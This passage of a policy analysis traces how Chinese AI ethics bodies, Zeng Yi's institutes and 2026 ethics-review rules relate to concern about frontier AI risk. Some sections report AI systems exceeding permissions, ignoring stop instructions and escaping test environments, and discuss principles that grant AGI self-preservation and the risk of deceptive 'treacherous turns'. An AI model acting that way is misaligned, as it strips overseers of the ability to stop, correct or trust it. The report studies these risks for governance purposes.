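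In the full Chinese text, the committee told officials to define the limits of their own power over AI and not to infringe people's privacy, freedom or dignity. It told developers to strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms, to avoid bias. It said suppliers should tell users clearly when a product contains AI, offer a simple way to opt out, and prepare emergency plans and compensation arrangements. It also said users should report any security flaws or gaps in the law they find.

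But the norms, like the principles, have no enforcement mechanism. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation, opens with a note that the document neither specifies how the norms will be enforced nor mentions punishments. Article 23 made the committee responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their implementation. Under Article 24, ministries, companies, universities and associations "may" write more detailed versions, so the committee could not require them to.

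The call to "ensure that AI is always under human control" is in Article 3, among the basic requirements, under the heading of controllability and trustworthiness. It comes at the end of a list of people's rights to make their own decisions, to accept or refuse AI services, to withdraw from an interaction at any time, and to stop a system's operation at any time.

The right to stop a system at any time bears directly on loss of control. The other rights are closer to consumer protection. A shopper who turns off personalised recommendations is exercising human control in this sense, and recommendation algorithms were a live political issue in China in 2021. The committee's wording covers both the shopper and the operator of a dangerous future system, and it does not show which one the members mainly had in mind.

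The rest of the document favours the more ordinary reading. Article 5 again covers agile governance, but without the sentence about future, more advanced AI. The committee instead advised officials to recognise both the potential and the limits of AI, and not to lose touch with reality or chase quick results. Article 8 calls for stronger study of the potential risks of AI development, with monitoring, assessment and an early-warning mechanism, but it does not single out more capable systems. Another clause in Article 3 warns against both underestimating and exaggerating ethical risks. The introduction to the norms lists privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as the public concerns that the drafters took into account.

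### When catastrophic risk entered policy

Singer and colleagues write that concerns about catastrophic risk had circulated among Chinese technical experts since at least the late 2010s and "first surfaced significantly in the policy ecosystem" with the 2021 norms. They cite the norms' clause on human control as evidence.

The two texts from 2019 make this date doubtful. One could perhaps set aside the Beijing AI Principles because a research academy issued them, although MOST and the city government fund that academy. The Governance Principles are much harder to set aside, because the committee wrote them under the same ministry and chairman as the norms, and neither document has legal force. Two years before the norms, the committee had asked for continuing research on the risks of AI systems more advanced than any that then existed.

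Singer and colleagues could reasonably reply that one sentence on research is not "significant", whereas the 2021 clause is a requirement that applies to all AI activities. But that clause is also a single sentence, and it no longer includes the reference to advanced AI that would tie it to frontier risk. Judging by the texts, national policy documents first addressed more capable future systems in 2019, and an explicit demand for human control followed in 2021, but the committee never combined the two.

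Neither document mentions catastrophe, extinction, weapons of mass destruction, or an AI system that resists being switched off. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed in November 2023, refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, so it is a much better marker for catastrophic risk in the strict sense.

### From the norms to the Global AI Governance Initiative

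Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. It sets out what China wants from international AI governance, and much of it concerns sovereignty and development. The initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and barriers that disrupt the supply chain. It calls for a bigger voice for developing countries and supports discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI.

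The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also calls on research and development entities to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" in its official English version. This wording differs a little from CSET's translation of the 2021 norms, but the Chinese clause, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, is identical in both documents.

The initiative also borrows whole phrases from the 2019 principles where it deals with the theft and leaking of personal information and with bias at each stage from data collection to application. The table compares some of the wording across the three Chinese texts.

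| Wording | 2019 Principles | 2021 Norms | 2023 Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agile governance" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust | Yes | Yes, in a longer list | Yes |
| "People-centred" development | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI "always under human control" | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that always develops in a direction beneficial to humanity | Yes | No | Yes, with "the progress of human civilisation" |
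| Research on risks from future, more advanced AI | Yes | No | No |

So many matches are very unlikely to be coincidence. Whoever drafted the initiative almost certainly worked from the committee's texts, or from other official documents that had copied them. The committee wrote the clause more than a year before ChatGPT came out and two years before Bletchley, so it can't have come from the alarm that followed. This supports the idea that the ethics institutions made the later turn to frontier risk easier.

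The committee supplied wording for the initiative, but it is much less certain that it made officials worry about frontier risk. The initiative kept a version of the 2019 sentence's reassuring language about AI developing for humanity's benefit, but dropped its request for research on future risks, the part that most clearly concerned frontier risk. Officials also habitually reuse approved phrases, and a drafter can copy a line on human control without being persuaded that AI might escape it.

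The context of the human control clause also changed. In 2021 the committee tied human control to the rights of people who use AI. The 2023 initiative puts it in a paragraph on testing AI by level of risk and makes developers responsible for it. A separate paragraph, which begins "We should put ethics first", covers ethical guidelines, accountability and ethics review but doesn't mention human control. If the ethics institutions had brought human control under their own guidelines and reviews, it would probably appear in that paragraph.

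### The seven members in 2025 and 2026

The committee could have influenced later work through its members as well as through the wording of its documents. DigiChina's announcement of the principles lists all seven members and their employers. At least four of them already led, or went on to lead, institutions that now work on frontier safety.

| Member | Employer in 2019 | Post in 2025 or 2026 | Connection to frontier safety |
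|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan (chair) | Tsinghua University | Dean of Schwarzman College and of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Among the leaders of CnAISDA |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Professor at the academy; dean of Beijing-AISI | Runs a city-level safety institute; among the leaders of CnAISDA |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University | Chairman of BAAI | BAAI belongs to CnAISDA |
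| Zhou Bowen | JD.com | Head of Shanghai AI Laboratory | The laboratory belongs to CnAISDA and does technical safety research |
| Li Renhan | Shanghai University | Not confirmed | None known |
| Gao Qiqi | East China University of Political Science and Law | Not confirmed | None known |
| Yin Qi | Megvii, a facial-recognition company | Not confirmed | None known |

SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a conference biography from Singapore, describes Zeng as the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). The entries for Xue and Zeng under CnAISDA come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which also names Andrew Yao as a leader. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, so it has a reason to look for like-minded people in China. However,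 Singer and colleagues describe the three in similar terms.

The last three rows are weak evidence in either direction. Singer and colleagues do not profile Li, Gao and Yin among CnAISDA's builders, but they do not profile Huang and Zhou either, and a law school or a technology company may house work on AI risk that foreign surveys have missed. Still, the committee did not move into frontier safety as a group.

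Of the four who have a connection, Xue has the fullest public record. Singer and colleagues report that he signed two of the first three IDAIS statements and co-authored "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", a 2024 article in *Science* that warns of an irreversible loss of human control. He also led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that treats AI safety as a global public good. On 30 April 2026 he spoke at an event on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill, according to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

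Xue usually talks about subjects other than frontier risk. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) translates a speech he gave at Tsinghua a few months after the Washington event. In it, he argues that AI will need new infrastructure, institutions and habits before society gets much out of it, as cars once needed roads and driving licences. He mentions predictions of AGI within two or three years mainly to argue against the belief that technology decides everything. He says that people should keep "ultimate decision-making authority and control", but he is talking about how to divide work between employees and machines. Xue, the committee's chairman, was still using the idea of human control in the broad sense of the 2021 norms five years later.

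### Overlap and prominence

The members were eminent before the committee existed, and eminent people in this field collect appointments, so four out of seven is less striking than it looks. Xue's profile at Schwarzman College lists a dozen posts besides his deanship, including counsellor to the State Council, adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon University, non-resident fellow at the Brookings Institution and member of a United Nations committee on public administration. The chairmanship of the national expert committee appears in the middle of the list. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, on the website of Zeng's research project, lists Zeng as an adviser to the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization as well as MOST. Whoever set up the AI safety network in Beijing wanted well-known people with foreign contacts, and would have considered Xue and Zeng even if they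 had never served on the committee.

MOST had also appointed an earlier committee, the Strategic Advisory Committee, in November 2017, with 27 members to advise on major AI projects. One member told a business newspaper that their job was to guide the development of the AI industry. Although ethics was not the committee's purpose, its members included Xue and Wen Gao, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on AGI with Huang. An industrial committee therefore also had connections to frontier risk, as one would expect if both committees drew on the same small elite.

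People also mostly reached the later posts by routes other than the ethics committee. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and Xue's institute there co-hosted its launch in Paris. Huang was already running BAAI when he wrote about AGI. Zhou left JD.com in 2021, founded a start-up and became a professor at Tsinghua before taking over Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2024, and his technical reputation seems enough to explain that appointment. Of the four people whom Singer and colleagues single out as CnAISDA's builders, Yao has been the most outspoken about extinction, and he had no seat on the committee. Neither did Fu Ying, although she led work on a separate set of AI principles in 2019.

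The committee may still have had some influence. It gave a policy scholar, several scientists and two company representatives an official reason to discuss AI risk with each other years before the subject became fashionable. It may also have made raising loss of control with officials safer for a professor, since MOST had already published a document calling for human control, especially if he had chaired the committee that wrote it. Singer and colleagues seem to agree, since they count the 2021 norms as part of Xue's work on frontier safety within China. However, their account of how CnAISDA came about gives the committee no role beyond the norms and a line in two biographies, and puts far more weight on Bletchley and the international statements of 2023.

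The objection from prominence is weaker for Zeng than for the others, because nearly all his advisory posts are about AI ethics or governance and several date from 2019 and 2020. His ethics work is a large part of why he is prominent.

### The committee after 2023

The committee survived MOST's 2023 reorganisation at least in name. SCAI's April 2025 biography of Zeng lists him as a current member. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), dated 16 July, calls Xue the committee's director, and Pekingnology called him its chair around the same time. Xue reviewed Pekingnology's translation of his speech before publication, so he had a chance to correct the title in the introduction if it was outdated.

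People can keep a committee title after the committee stops working, and there is little sign that this one is still active. The 2021 norms are its last known major document, and other bodies have produced the government's later texts on AI ethics. In September 2023, MOST and nine other institutions issued trial measures on ethics review for science and technology in general. The measures had the approval of the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body for which MOST had just become the office. In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued a pilot guideline on ethics review for AI in particular, according to *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026).

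Reading too much into the committee's absence from these two documents would be unfair, since an expert panel could not have issued binding measures by itself. Its members may still advise officials in private, and Xue has other ways to reach the State Council. But Article 25 of the norms provides for revisions as AI develops, and no revised version appears to have followed, so the committee's current position on human control dates from fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT.

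## Zeng Yi's institutes, from AI ethics to extinction risk

Zeng Yi has gone much further on frontier risk than the national expert committee did as a body. He has written about AI principles since 2018, later warned the United Nations about human extinction, and now runs Beijing's municipal safety institute. He has often worked with the same few colleagues. Of the people who contributed to the 2019 documents, he is probably the best case for studying whether work on ethics led to work on frontier risk or only came before it.

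### The 2018 comparison of AI principles

In December 2018, five months before the Beijing AI Principles came out, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles from around the world. Thirteen came from universities, professional societies and non-profits, four from governments and ten from companies. The researchers chose keywords for ten topics, such as fairness and privacy, and used a statistical model of word meanings to add similar terms. They counted a document as covering a topic if it used any of these words even once, which is a low bar.

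The tenth topic was AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 documents still omitted. Zeng and colleagues recommended "long-term strategic design" for both so that people could prepare for the risks. Their paper also uses the phrases "long-term planning" and "potential risks". All three ideas reappear in the last of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, whose drafting Zeng led, so the AGI clause was very probably his own contribution.

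The paper may also be the source of the 2021 norms' clause on human control, which Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeats. The researchers listed "human control" among their keywords for safety, and they quoted a 2017 guideline from the engineers' association IEEE that autonomous systems should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". Zeng later contributed to the norms. The idea is obvious and the resemblance may be chance, but if the committee did borrow it, the clause goes back to a foreign ethics document.

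Zeng and colleagues thought existing principles were too human-centred, a criticism few Western ethicists would have made. They wanted "harmonious" principles that would treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". One of the 27 documents, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, was on their own institute's website.

### A survey on strong AI

Between 18 May and 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Zeng's researchers asked people in China whether anyone could or should build "strong AI", meaning AGI and superintelligence together. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reported 1,032 valid responses. About 77 per cent of respondents thought that people should develop strong AI, and about 68 per cent thought it would pose an existential risk. Respondents could skip questions, but if everyone answered both, at least 45 per cent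 held both opinions. About 69 per cent thought strong AI could live in harmony with people, and roughly the same share thought people were willing to live in harmony with it.

The sample is not representative of China as a whole. The researchers posted the questionnaire online and shared it on WeChat, so it mostly reached their own contacts and people those contacts knew. Fewer than a third of respondents worked on AI. Only about 55 were scholars in the humanities or social sciences. This group was the least supportive of developing strong AI, though 64 per cent of them still favoured it.

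The respondents included 63 scientists with academic honours, whom the researchers invited through BAAI and three professional societies. Huang Tiejun of BAAI helped with the early discussions and helped recruit participants. In this group, 72 per cent saw an existential risk, slightly more than in the whole sample, but 79 per cent still favoured development. Only about three of them expected AI to reach human level before 2030. AI researchers in general were less convinced of the risk than people outside the field.

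Respondents to an open question about risks most often mentioned problems that uncontrollable strong AI would cause. Others worried about unemployment and inequality. Zeng and Sun classed all of these, including the destruction of humanity, as "ethical issues", and recommended ethics research on strong AI before anyone builds it. They did not want to stop development, partly because most respondents looked forward to the benefits.

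This is a very clear case of frontier risk being studied under an ethics label. It is also an early one, since the fieldwork ended two months before the committee published its 2021 norms. The fieldwork relied on contacts at the academy that had issued the 2019 principles. Both facts support the view that ethics institutions made the later shift to extinction risk easier, at least for Zeng. The report came out only in March 2023, though, when AGI was already a fashionable subject.

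### Living with superintelligence

In January 2023 another of Zeng's bodies, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, drafted rules for a society shared by people and such machines. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023) lists eleven principles for AGI and superintelligence, six for people and five for everybody.

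The document reads strangely beside Western work on loss of control. It assumes that AGI and superintelligence would be alive, and says they should have consciousness, emotions, and at least as much empathy and altruism as people, and should obey human laws. They should also protect their own existence, so long as this does not endanger anyone else and no court has ruled against them. Many safety researchers think self-preservation is one of the main reasons an AI might resist being switched off. The document also says that people should respect the privacy of AGI and should not threaten its survival as a group unless they face an extreme existential risk.

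The drafters had two reasons for optimism. They argued that a superintelligence would surpass people in every ability, so it would probably surpass them in empathy and altruism too. They also argued that people could improve their chances by treating animals and plants better, because a species that can't live in harmony with existing life is less likely to do so with new kinds. The first argument is weak because a system could understand human feelings very well and use that understanding to deceive people, which is more or less the "treacherous turn" that Wen Gao and Huang had discussed in 2021. The drafters partly allowed for this by also making people responsible for checking and verifying the AI they create.

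### The extinction statement and the Security Council

Four months later, in May 2023, Zeng signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues report that he also warned of possible extinction when he briefed the UN Security Council. They date the briefing to October 2023, while Kris Yotam's wiki article *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)* gives July, but both dates are before the Bletchley summit.

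Zeng's group had been asking about existential risk two years before these events, and the symbiosis principles already made an exception for it, so neither event looks like a change of view. In 2023 it was mostly the audience that changed, and ChatGPT and the alarm among foreign scientists surely contributed to that.

Zeng proposed an international remedy from early on. In an essay on AI cooperation, Zeng (2021) called for a lasting international mechanism and pointed to brain research, where observatories share data worldwide. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, September 2024) called for a global framework with the United Nations as the "main channel". Countries would use the framework to address current risks and jointly study potential catastrophic or existential risks.

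### Beijing-AISI

Zeng signed that 2024 article as director of the newly founded Beijing-AISI. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University. The institute's job is to build a framework for AI safety and governance, to give AI innovation "solid security assurance", and to connect research with companies' self-regulation and government oversight. This is mainly a research and advisory role. The bureau is an industry department, whereas a research centre of the science ministry had funded Zeng's 2018 comparison under a project on the social ethics of AI.

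Zeng also directs a laboratory for "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems more capable than people to act as people intend. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Zeng kept his earlier posts when he took on these new ones. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, a profile from a British research programme on responsible AI, lists him as head of the safety institute, the superalignment laboratory and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance.

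Beijing-AISI has published a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench. Some of them place AI agents in simulated operating systems and databases or give them long tasks. Some models exceeded their permissions, and some did not stop when a person told them to, according to a summary in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The summary doesn't name the models or give failure rates, so it is hard to know how worrying this is. The tests bear directly on loss of control, and BAAI's FlagEval had nothing like them in 2024. They also check whether AI systems stop when told to, whereas the 2021 norms had only asserted a right to stop them at any time.

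The institute's standing beyond the city is less certain. DigiChina noticed that CnAISDA's member list did not include the institute, although it did include the Institute of Automation, where Zeng was a professor.

### The 2025 World Internet Conference report

The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, China's highest-profile forum on internet governance. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge have led two reports for the conference's AI committee. They also chaired the launch of an international research network on AI development and governance, according to Liu Chao Lab (2025).

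*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2025 World Internet Conference publication to which they and about 40 others contributed, makes safety the foremost aim of global AI governance. It describes risks to strategic stability, international security and "even human survival", according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, and discusses loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence.

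The group looked for models in other fields, drawing on the International Atomic Energy Agency's combination of strict inspections and technical help, the UN climate panel's repeated scientific assessments, and the World Health Organization's system for reporting outbreaks quickly across borders. It thought AI was too different for governments to copy any of these outright. It also blamed export controls and "zero-sum" thinking for weakening cooperation, a complaint the Chinese government shares.

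Its proposals go much further than Zeng's 2019 call for "strategic designs", and put the United Nations at the centre. Countries would agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten human survival, and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive areas such as missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They would share evaluation tools and warn each other early. If they found a catastrophic risk, they could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the deployment of models.

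Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC, given the regulator's close ties to the conference. It also noticed that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety. Experts led this discussion, and there was little sign that political leaders had joined in.

### Five risk areas in the 2026 report

The second report, published in November 2026, had a larger cast. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the contributors, along with staff from CAICT, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei and several foreign safety organisations. The writing group left out military AI and sorted the remaining risks into five areas:

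- misuse and crime, such as fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge
- information integrity, such as deepfakes and false news
- critical systems, such as failures of AI in hospitals, banks and power supply
- social cognition and structural risks, such as lost jobs and weaker independent judgement
- catastrophic and existential risks, chiefly loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities

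The group considered the first three the most pressing because they were already doing considerable harm. Its evidence included an OECD count of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The 2025 report also drew on the OECD's monitor but gave a figure of more than 7,900 for 2024. A cumulative total or a change of method might explain the gap. The 2026 group also warned that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents.

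Catastrophic and existential risks come last in the list, and the group wrote that nobody yet understands well enough what conditions could trigger them. This sounds more tentative than the 2025 warning about human survival. The group was blunt about superintelligence, however, saying that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that it could control such a system, and that research, development and deployment leading towards one should proceed cautiously until developers have established adequate safety. It cited incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got beyond their test environments and affected real systems.

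The group set priorities by urgency and potential severity, so a poorly understood risk could still warrant early action. For harms that could be widespread and irreversible, it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance, and remain able to take over or shut down the system.

### The readiness of 24 countries

Much of the 2026 report assesses how well prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income (including China), and the other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The researchers divided readiness into six dimensions and 22 indicators, which they broke down into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They looked for answers in laws, official websites and other public records up to 31 August 2026.

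The researchers graded each country on each indicator from S (the best) to D, depending on which combination of facts they could find. Grades S and A mean that the country has "relatively stable arrangements". The researchers did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

| Dimension | Grades that were S or A | Strongest indicator (countries with S or A) | Weakest indicator (countries with S or A) |
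|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16) | Government's own resources and implementation (7) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and tracking risks (16) | AI registers, audits and anomaly detection (6) |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border alerts and joint exercises (7) |
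| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Governments have mostly done the parts that need committees and documents, and fewer have the measures that matter most in an emergency. The group linked five indicators in particular to catastrophic risk. These include controls on deployment, where only five countries did well, and cross-border alerts, where seven did.

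The method favours countries that publish a lot, because the researchers answered "no" whenever they found no evidence. This may partly explain why high-income countries did better overall. The group acknowledged that it might have missed some countries' arrangements.

One grading rule illustrates how far Zeng's group had moved. On the indicator for laws, policies and ethical rules, a country with a national AI strategy and a set of ethical principles, but no AI legislation or binding rules, receives a C. An A requires dedicated AI rules or legislation and a regulator that has investigated or acted against a specific product. By this standard, the 2019 principles, which Zeng worked on twice, would have earned a country very little credit on their own.

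### Harmony, a broad list and the United Nations

Harmony between people and AI is the most distinctive idea in Zeng's ethics work. It appeared as a recommendation in 2018 and in two survey questions in 2021. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) presented "Harmonious AI" as one of several schools of thought, alongside MIRI's "Friendly AI" and UC Berkeley's "human-compatible AI". In the 2026 report, the group instead discussed superintelligence in terms of control and scientific guarantees. Zeng's own vocabulary may have shifted too. In *Superintelligence development*, a February 2026 China Daily interview about why safety should come first, he said that AGI generally means an "information processing tool". In 2023 his centre had used almost the same phrase for lifeless machines and counted AGI among the living. He was describing common usage in the interview,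 so this is only weak evidence of a shift.

The broad list of harms is easier to find. The 2026 group covered the loss of control over superintelligence, and also an experiment in which school students who practised mathematics with an AI tutor then did about 17 per cent worse than others in exams without it. This breadth is weak evidence of an inheritance from AI ethics, because most people who write about AI risk for governments would be as comfortable with that range as an ethics committee, and reports with dozens of contributing organisations tend to grow longer anyway.

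The preference for the United Nations is even weaker evidence of Zeng's influence. His advisory work for UN bodies might explain it, but the Chinese government has traditionally preferred to work through the UN on most issues, and a report for a conference organised by the CAC would probably have put the UN at the centre whoever wrote it. In 2026 the UN was only one of several bodies with a role. The group's main proposals were practical ones, such as comparable model evaluations, checks on companies' safety commitments and shared incident reports.

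The clearest link between the ethics work and the later reports is their shared staff. All three people who wrote the 2018 comparison were in the writing group for the 2025 report, and two of them, Zeng and Lu Enmeng, also helped to write the 2026 one. Lu had worked on the Beijing AI Principles and the symbiosis principles as well. The methods are also similar. In 2018 the team checked 27 documents against ten topics, and in 2026 it checked 24 countries against 22 indicators, this time looking for evidence of what had been done as well as what had been said.

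### Whether the concern came before the ethics documents

The 2018 comparison shows that Zeng was already interested in superintelligence before he drafted any of the 2019 principles, so he brought the subject to BAAI's document. He could have come to it through his scientific work, since his laboratory studies brain-inspired AI and has built a software platform meant for AGI. Another possible source is the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in 2017. The 2018 paper cites the Asilomar principles' warning about AI that improves itself.

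The two subjects overlap somewhat in time, because that 2018 paper was also ethics research. In it, Zeng and colleagues called for planning and did not mention extinction. The stronger concern appears in the 2021 survey, after Zeng had worked for two years on ethics documents for BAAI, the ministry and UNESCO. Conversations in those groups or the foreign literature may have strengthened his concern, but he does not seem to have explained which.

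On balance, ethics seems to have been more a way for Zeng to raise his concern than the source of it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist who wanted officials to plan for superintelligence had few respectable ways to bring it up, and a ministry that was paying for research on the social ethics of AI gave him one.

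## Ethics review of AI research projects

The 2021 norms called for developers to strengthen ethics review but gave nobody the power to stop a project. Between 2022 and 2026, Party and government bodies wrote a binding review procedure. An organisation that wants to develop an AI system with possible ethical risks must now submit its plan to reviewers, who can reject it. In principle, reviewers could block a dangerous model before anyone trains it, though the officials who wrote the rules seem to have had other harms in mind.

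### From the 2022 opinions to the 2026 measures

In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (English version, CSET, 2025), which cover science and technology in general. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) later called them the "top-level design" for what followed. Zeng Yi welcomed them in a newspaper article signed as a member of the national expert committee. In *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology*, Zeng (2022) thought that much would depend on how China implemented them.

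In September 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and other bodies issued trial review measures that turned the opinions into a procedure. They wanted to fix unclear responsibilities and irregular procedures in existing reviews, according to *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023). The Chinese text of the measures begins with research on people and on laboratory animals, which ethics committees have traditionally reviewed. Much AI research falls under a third heading, for work that involves neither directly but may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

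In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued ethics review guidelines that cite the 2021 norms, which carry no penalties, as one of their bases. The bureau also made the management, development, supply and use of AI subject to review, the same four activities that the norms cover.

MIIT issued the AI-specific rules, the AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Service Measures, with nine other bodies, including MOST and the CAC. The notice is dated 20 March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*, but the ministry released it on 2 April. Wei Yiming, an expert whom Yao quotes, called the measures an extension and refinement of the existing ethics framework. That description is accurate, because the 2023 measures still apply to anything the new ones don't cover.

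The drafters named the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures as their basis, but not the 2021 norms. They made "controllability and trustworthiness", a heading from the norms, one of the things reviewers check, but left out the norms' stronger requirement that AI always remain under human control.

### Who needs a committee

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial English translation of the final measures. Under Article 9, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own AI work and "shall" establish ethics committees. They must provide each committee with staff, offices and money, and make sure it can work independently.

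The August 2025 draft, as the Xinmin Evening News quoted it in October 2025, limited this duty to 有条件的单位, literally "units that have the conditions". The final text drops this condition, which *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China) translates as "where conditions permit".

The final version of Article 9 differs less from the draft than it appears to. It requires ethics committees in accordance with Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which obliges an AI organisation to have one if its research touches an ethically sensitive field. The draft excused organisations that lacked the means to set up a committee, while the final version seems to excuse those whose research isn't sensitive. Article 4 doesn't define "sensitive", so a company probably has some freedom to decide that its work doesn't count. An organisation without a committee must still send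 any project within the measures' scope to an outside service centre.

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the draft, makes it possible to compare the two versions.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that Article 4 of the 2023 measures covers |
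| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from the expected application |
| Privacy | No separate heading in the review criteria | A separate heading |
| Service centres | No rule against one centre doing both reviews of a project | One centre may not do both |
| Laws named for punishing violations | Law on scientific and technological progress | The same law, plus those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

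The second row matters most for frontier risk. Weapons misuse is by definition unintended by the developer, and the final version no longer includes an instruction for applicants to consider misuse.

### From application to decision

The person in charge of a project applies to the organisation's committee. The application includes the research plan, the algorithms, the sources of data, the testing methods and the expected users. It also needs an assessment of ethical risks, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules.

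The committee then chooses a procedure. Two members can handle a simplified review if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if the applicant is making a small change to an approved plan. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish within 72 hours. All other applications go to a full meeting of at least five members, whose combined expertise must cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They can invite outside advisers, who have no vote.

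Under the 2023 measures, an ethics committee must have at least seven members, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision, according to a patent attorney's summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. If the same rule applies to AI reviews, a project needs four votes to be approved at a meeting of five, so two members can block it by voting against it.

Reviewers look at six subjects:

- human well-being, including whether the benefits reasonably justify the risks
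- fairness, including bias in training data and the exploitation of workers by algorithms
- controllability and trustworthiness, including whether users can intervene in a system's basic operation
- transparency about a system's purpose, logic and potential risks
- accountability, including logs that allow people to trace a problem to its source
- privacy

The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee. After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks. The committee reviews most projects again at least once a year, and can suspend or end a project.

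### Second reviews, service centres and breaches

Outside experts must do a second review of three kinds of project: human–machine integration that strongly affects people's behaviour, emotions or health; models or applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society; and highly autonomous decision-making in settings where safety or health is at risk. According to Geopolitechs, all three were already on the 2023 list of high-risk activities, so officials apparently added no new hazards to the list in the three years when concern about frontier risk was growing fastest.

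After a project has passed its first review, a private company applies to the provincial authorities for a second review, and a centrally owned state company applies to the relevant ministry. The authorities form a panel, which has 30 days to decide whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. The organisation's own committee, or the service centre that did the first review, then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. Follow-up reviews of these projects take place at least every six months.

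A project can skip the panel if it already needs a registration or licence under the rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and if the check for that registration or licence covers ethics. MIIT's April 2026 official explanation of the measures presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

Service centres are specialised bodies that local governments or ministries may set up inside existing organisations. They review projects for organisations that have no suitable committee, carry out second reviews when authorities ask, and offer training and advice. A centre may not do both reviews of the same project, which removes an obvious conflict of interest, but nothing in the article stops it from advising a company on a project and then reviewing it. This could soon matter, because MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center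 as oversight expands* reports that one of the ministry's research arms is preparing a centre that would both advise on projects and review them.

The measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to the four laws in the table and to other rules, so the penalty for skipping a review depends on whether one of those laws covers the conduct. The targets of the CAC's April 2026 enforcement campaign included missing registrations, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, unlabelled AI content and false or harmful information, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. The guide does not list missing ethics reviews among the targets.

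### A model that might help make a pathogen or copy itself

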